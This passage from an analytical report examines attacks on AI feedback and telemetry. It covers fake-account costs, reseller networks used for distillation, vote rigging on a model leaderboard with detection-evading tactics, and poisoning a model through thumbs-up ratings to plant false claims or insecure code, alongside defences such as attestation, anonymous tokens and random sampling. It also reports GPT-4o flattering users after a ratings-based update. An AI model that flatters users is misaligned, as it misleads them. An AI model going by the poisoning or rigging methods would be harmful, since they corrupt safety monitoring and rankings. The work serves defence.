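| 100,000 | 5% | 5,263 | $421 | $5,370 |
| 20 million | 1% | 202,020 | $16,200 | $206,000 |
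| 20 million | 5% | 1,052,632 | $84,200 | $1.07 million |

The table assumes that one verification buys one account, that each account sends one report, and that the company blocks no accounts and requires only a phone number. It also assumes that the price per verification stays the same however many the attacker buys, which is doubtful for a million accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index covers only text-message verification so far, so the estimate leaves out software, internet addresses and labour. The real cost would be higher, perhaps several times so.

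Even so, many attackers could afford to skew a small count. With 100,000 genuine users and ε = 1, about 1,690 fake users can halve the rate of harm reported by the yes-or-no counter, and verifying their accounts would cost between $135 and $1,720.

The cost of an attack depends on the number of people who report, who may be a small fraction of the product's users. If a service has 20 million users but only 100,000 send feedback, an attacker pays the prices in the top half of the table.

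### Fraudulent networks on AI services

An attacker also has to keep the accounts running. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes them to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it accuses of using Claude's answers to train their own models. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

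The companies reached Claude through commercial services that resell access. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. If 20,000 such accounts each sent one report to a count with 100,000 genuine reporters, they would make up 17% of the reports, a larger share than the ones used in almost all the simulations. With 20 million genuine reporters, they would make up only 0.1%, and reaching 1% would take a network ten times as large. The 5% share of fake users assumed in most attack papers is therefore realistic for small counts, but reaching it in the largest counts would require far more accounts than Anthropic reports.

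The people running these accounts wanted Claude's answers and had no reason to distort feedback. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, and Anthropic traced them through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. An account that sent one false report a month would leave much less evidence, and a system like Apple's would discard much of it.

### Rigged votes on a model leaderboard

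Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names after the vote. It scores the models so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other.

To rig the ranking, an attacker has to recognise the models from their replies. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that, with well-chosen prompts, a simple classifier based on word counts recognised most of the target models with over 95% accuracy. The researchers then added fake votes to an offline copy of about 1.7 million real ones. Moving a leading model up one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, and lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. An attacker would need to submit about 206,000 prompts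 to cast those 3,127 votes, because the site picks models at random and the target seldom appears.

The paper also gives a formula for the cost of an attack. If the attacker submits N prompts and each account may submit at most k, then

cost = ⌈N/k⌉ × price of an account + N × cost per prompt + cost of the classifier.

The classifier cost about $440. With an assumed limit of 100 prompts per account, 206,000 prompts would take 2,060 accounts, which would cost $165 to $2,100 at the prices above. Rejecting repeated prompts would be a much stronger defence, because the attacker would have to prepare the classifier for every new prompt. The researchers estimate that this would cost about $2.20 per prompt, which comes to roughly $450,000. Private telemetry has no equivalent defence, because each report is only a noisy yes or no, which the attacker can repeat without preparing anything new.

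*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target model's score. In simulations on the same scale, an attacker who voted on every pair raised the target by about ten places with 20,000 votes, a little over 1% of the total. An attacker who acted only when the target appeared raised it by about four places. In some cases, a few hundred votes were enough to improve a model's ranking.

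The defences tested worked only partly. When votes that contradicted the models' past results were discarded, the attack still gained six or seven places. Looking for users with unusual voting patterns worked until the attacker mixed in ordinary votes. When these made up about 20% of the attacker's votes, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used a public set of over 100,000 votes. Rigging under 2% of the votes moved many models up two or three places, and rigging about 10% moved some up by as many as 20. The study also tested an attack without dishonest votes, in which the attacker writes prompts in a language the target model handles well and votes for the better reply, which is usually the target's. Similarly, people who tested a model only where it was known to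 fail, and reported each failure truthfully, would raise the reported rate of harmful replies.

All three studies simulated the voting. Min and colleagues used the live site only to collect replies and check that their classifier could recognise them. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues did experiment on the live leaderboard, but they submitted duplicate models and cast no fake votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes that study's claims of unequal treatment.

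It is unclear whether anyone has rigged the real ranking. The site's operators told researchers on the first of these studies that they knew of no attempts. An anonymous poster has claimed to have rigged the ranking to win bets on it. The operators replied that their defences filter out such votes, but the public exchange does not show whether the attack worked.

Betting markets can give people a financial motive to manipulate AI rankings. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a post by Castle, a company that sells bot detection, describes a market that will pay out according to which company leads Arena's text ranking at noon on 31 December 2026. It also describes how a song briefly reached first place in Spotify's US chart in June 2026 and a betting market paid out, after which Spotify removed more than 500,000 streams as artificial and moved the song down to fourth.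 Nobody has shown that bettors paid for the streams. But the correction came after the payout, and a false reading in safety monitoring could likewise be corrected too late, after a safety team had closed an investigation because of it.

### Poisoned ratings

Unlike leaderboard votes, which change a published ranking, ratings inside a chatbot may change the model itself. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether ordinary users could teach a model something false through thumbs up and thumbs down. Because users cannot write the model's replies, the attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then rewards it when it picks the false one.

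The researchers trained an open model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned. In a multiple-choice test, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time before training and 51% of the time afterwards. The figure rose to 65% if the attacker had also included the question "What is a Wag?" in the prompts. The model's score on a general test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would probably have missed the attack.

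The false claims appeared much less often when the model answered in its own words, showing up in only 16% of answers even with 5,000 of 10,000 ratings poisoned. An insecure coding habit carried over better. With 200 of 2,000 ratings poisoned, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended solutions, perhaps because it could already write such code and the poisoning only had to make it do so more often.

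The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. In a multiple-choice test on false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false answers from 34% to 73%. By contrast, a hundred fake users affect a telemetry count less as the number of genuine users grows. If the ratings result holds for larger systems, a developer that trains on ratings cannot rely on a large user base for protection, and the cost estimates above are too high for this kind of attack.

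Hillel and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards, and did not use any company's feedback system. They used GPT-5 only to check that a stronger model would follow the instruction to choose at random. A developer that keeps the prompts alongside the ratings could also search for prompts with this unusual instruction.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. No fake users were involved, so the case is evidence only that aggregated ratings can influence a model's behavior.

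### Checking who may report

Proofs of correct randomisation do not limit how many accounts one person can run, but several other controls make extra reports harder to obtain.

With device attestation, the maker of a phone or its operating system vouches that a report came from a genuine device running an unaltered app, usually using a secret key in the phone's hardware. Apple and Google offer such checks to app developers. An attacker then needs real phones, and at an assumed $50 each, the 5,263 fake users in the table would cost about $263,000, compared with at most $5,370 for text-message verifications. An unaltered app would also run the randomiser correctly, so a fake user could only give false answers or withhold reports.

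One phone can open many accounts, so the company also has to limit reports per device. Apple's DeviceCheck service lets a developer store two bits of information about each device on Apple's servers, and one bit is enough to mark a phone that has already reported this month. Attestation excludes people who use a web browser, an old phone or a modified operating system, and it makes the company depend on Apple or Google to decide which devices count as genuine. Attestation also fails if attackers extract a device's keys, take control of other people's phones or buy large numbers of cheap ones.

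Rate-limited anonymous tokens let a server enforce a limit without learning who is reporting. The Internet Engineering Task Force published standards for such tokens, called Privacy Pass, in 2024. In one version:

1. The device picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer.
2. The issuer checks the user's account and signs the disguised number. To enforce a limit, it might do this once a month for each account.
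3. The device removes the disguise. The signature remains valid, but the issuer has never seen the number underneath.
4. The device attaches the number and signature to its report, and the server accepts each number only once.

The server's list of used numbers could also enforce the one-commitment rule in the protocol by Sun, Imola and He without recording who took part. To protect privacy, devices need a way to check that everybody gets the same key, because an issuer that signed one user's tokens with a special key could recognise them later. Timing can also reveal a device's identity if it uses a token as soon as it collects it.

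These tokens limit reports per account, so an attacker with 5,263 accounts gets 5,263 tokens. If the company discovers the fake accounts a month later, it cannot find and remove their reports, because it designed the tokens to prevent anyone from linking reports to accounts. A compromise is to sign tokens for new accounts with a separate key. The server could then compare reports from new and old accounts, as in the earlier account-age example, but it would learn which group each reporter belongs to.

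Personhood credentials are meant to be limited to one per person. An issuer, such as a government office or an organisation that scans irises, checks that each applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. The software also derives a different pseudonym for each website, so a site can refuse a second report from the same person without two sites being able to match their records.

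Requiring credentials would exclude people without documents, people unwilling to have their eyes scanned, and possibly many children from the count. Some of them may be among those most exposed to harm. If a site accepts credentials from several issuers, one person may be able to get several. A corrupt issuer can also create credentials for invented people, and real holders can rent theirs out. If 5,263 people each accepted $10 to send a false report, the attack would cost about $53,000. For a 5% share among 20 million genuine reporters, it would cost about $10.5 million and involve about a million people, some of whom would probably reveal it.

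Selecting devices at random prevents attackers from volunteering their fake accounts. Suppose a service has 20 million genuine users and an attacker adds 5,263 accounts. If 100,000 genuine users choose to send feedback and all the fake accounts do too, 5% of the reports are fake. If the company instead picks 100,000 accounts at random, about 26 of them, or 0.03%, will be fake. Genuine users may ignore the request more often than fake ones do. If only one in ten genuine users replies and every selected fake account does, the fake share rises to about 0.26%.

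Selecting which accounts report is probably the easiest large improvement for a developer that now relies on voluntary feedback. It does nothing against an attacker who already controls 5% of all accounts, and it reduces the number of reports. Measuring a harm that affects 0.15% of users at ε = 1 takes about 3.7 million reports, so a sample of 100,000 would be useless. The server must also make the selection itself, from a list of accounts that existed beforehand, because an attacker could program fake devices to always select themselves if the choice were made on each device.

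### The absence of cases in private telemetry

None of the cases above involves locally private telemetry. The attacks on LDP described earlier all took place in simulations or on replayed data.

The lack of recorded attacks on LDP telemetry is weak evidence that they do not happen. Anthropic found its fraudulent accounts by linking many records from the same source, and Spotify could remove individual streams. An LDP server cannot identify the fake reports, and it may have deleted any data that would link them. If a team attributed the resulting change to chance or to an improvement in the model, it would have no incident to record.

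The absence of disclosed attacks is weak evidence that none have happened if the company would rarely detect and disclose one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody has attacked a particular counter. If the company would detect and disclose an attack nine times in ten, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If it would do so only one time in twenty, hearing nothing lowers the chance only to about 19%. These numbers are invented, but the second case seems closer to a system that cannot check individual reports and whose operator has no duty to publish what it finds.

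Attacks may still be rare because telemetry counts are usually secret, so an attacker cannot see whether the fake reports worked, and nobody can bet on the result. The most likely attackers are people with a direct interest in what the company does next, such as the makers of unwanted software whom Google was trying to catch by counting Chrome homepages. To get better evidence, a company could attack its own counter by having a thousand test accounts send "no" for a few months without warning the safety team.
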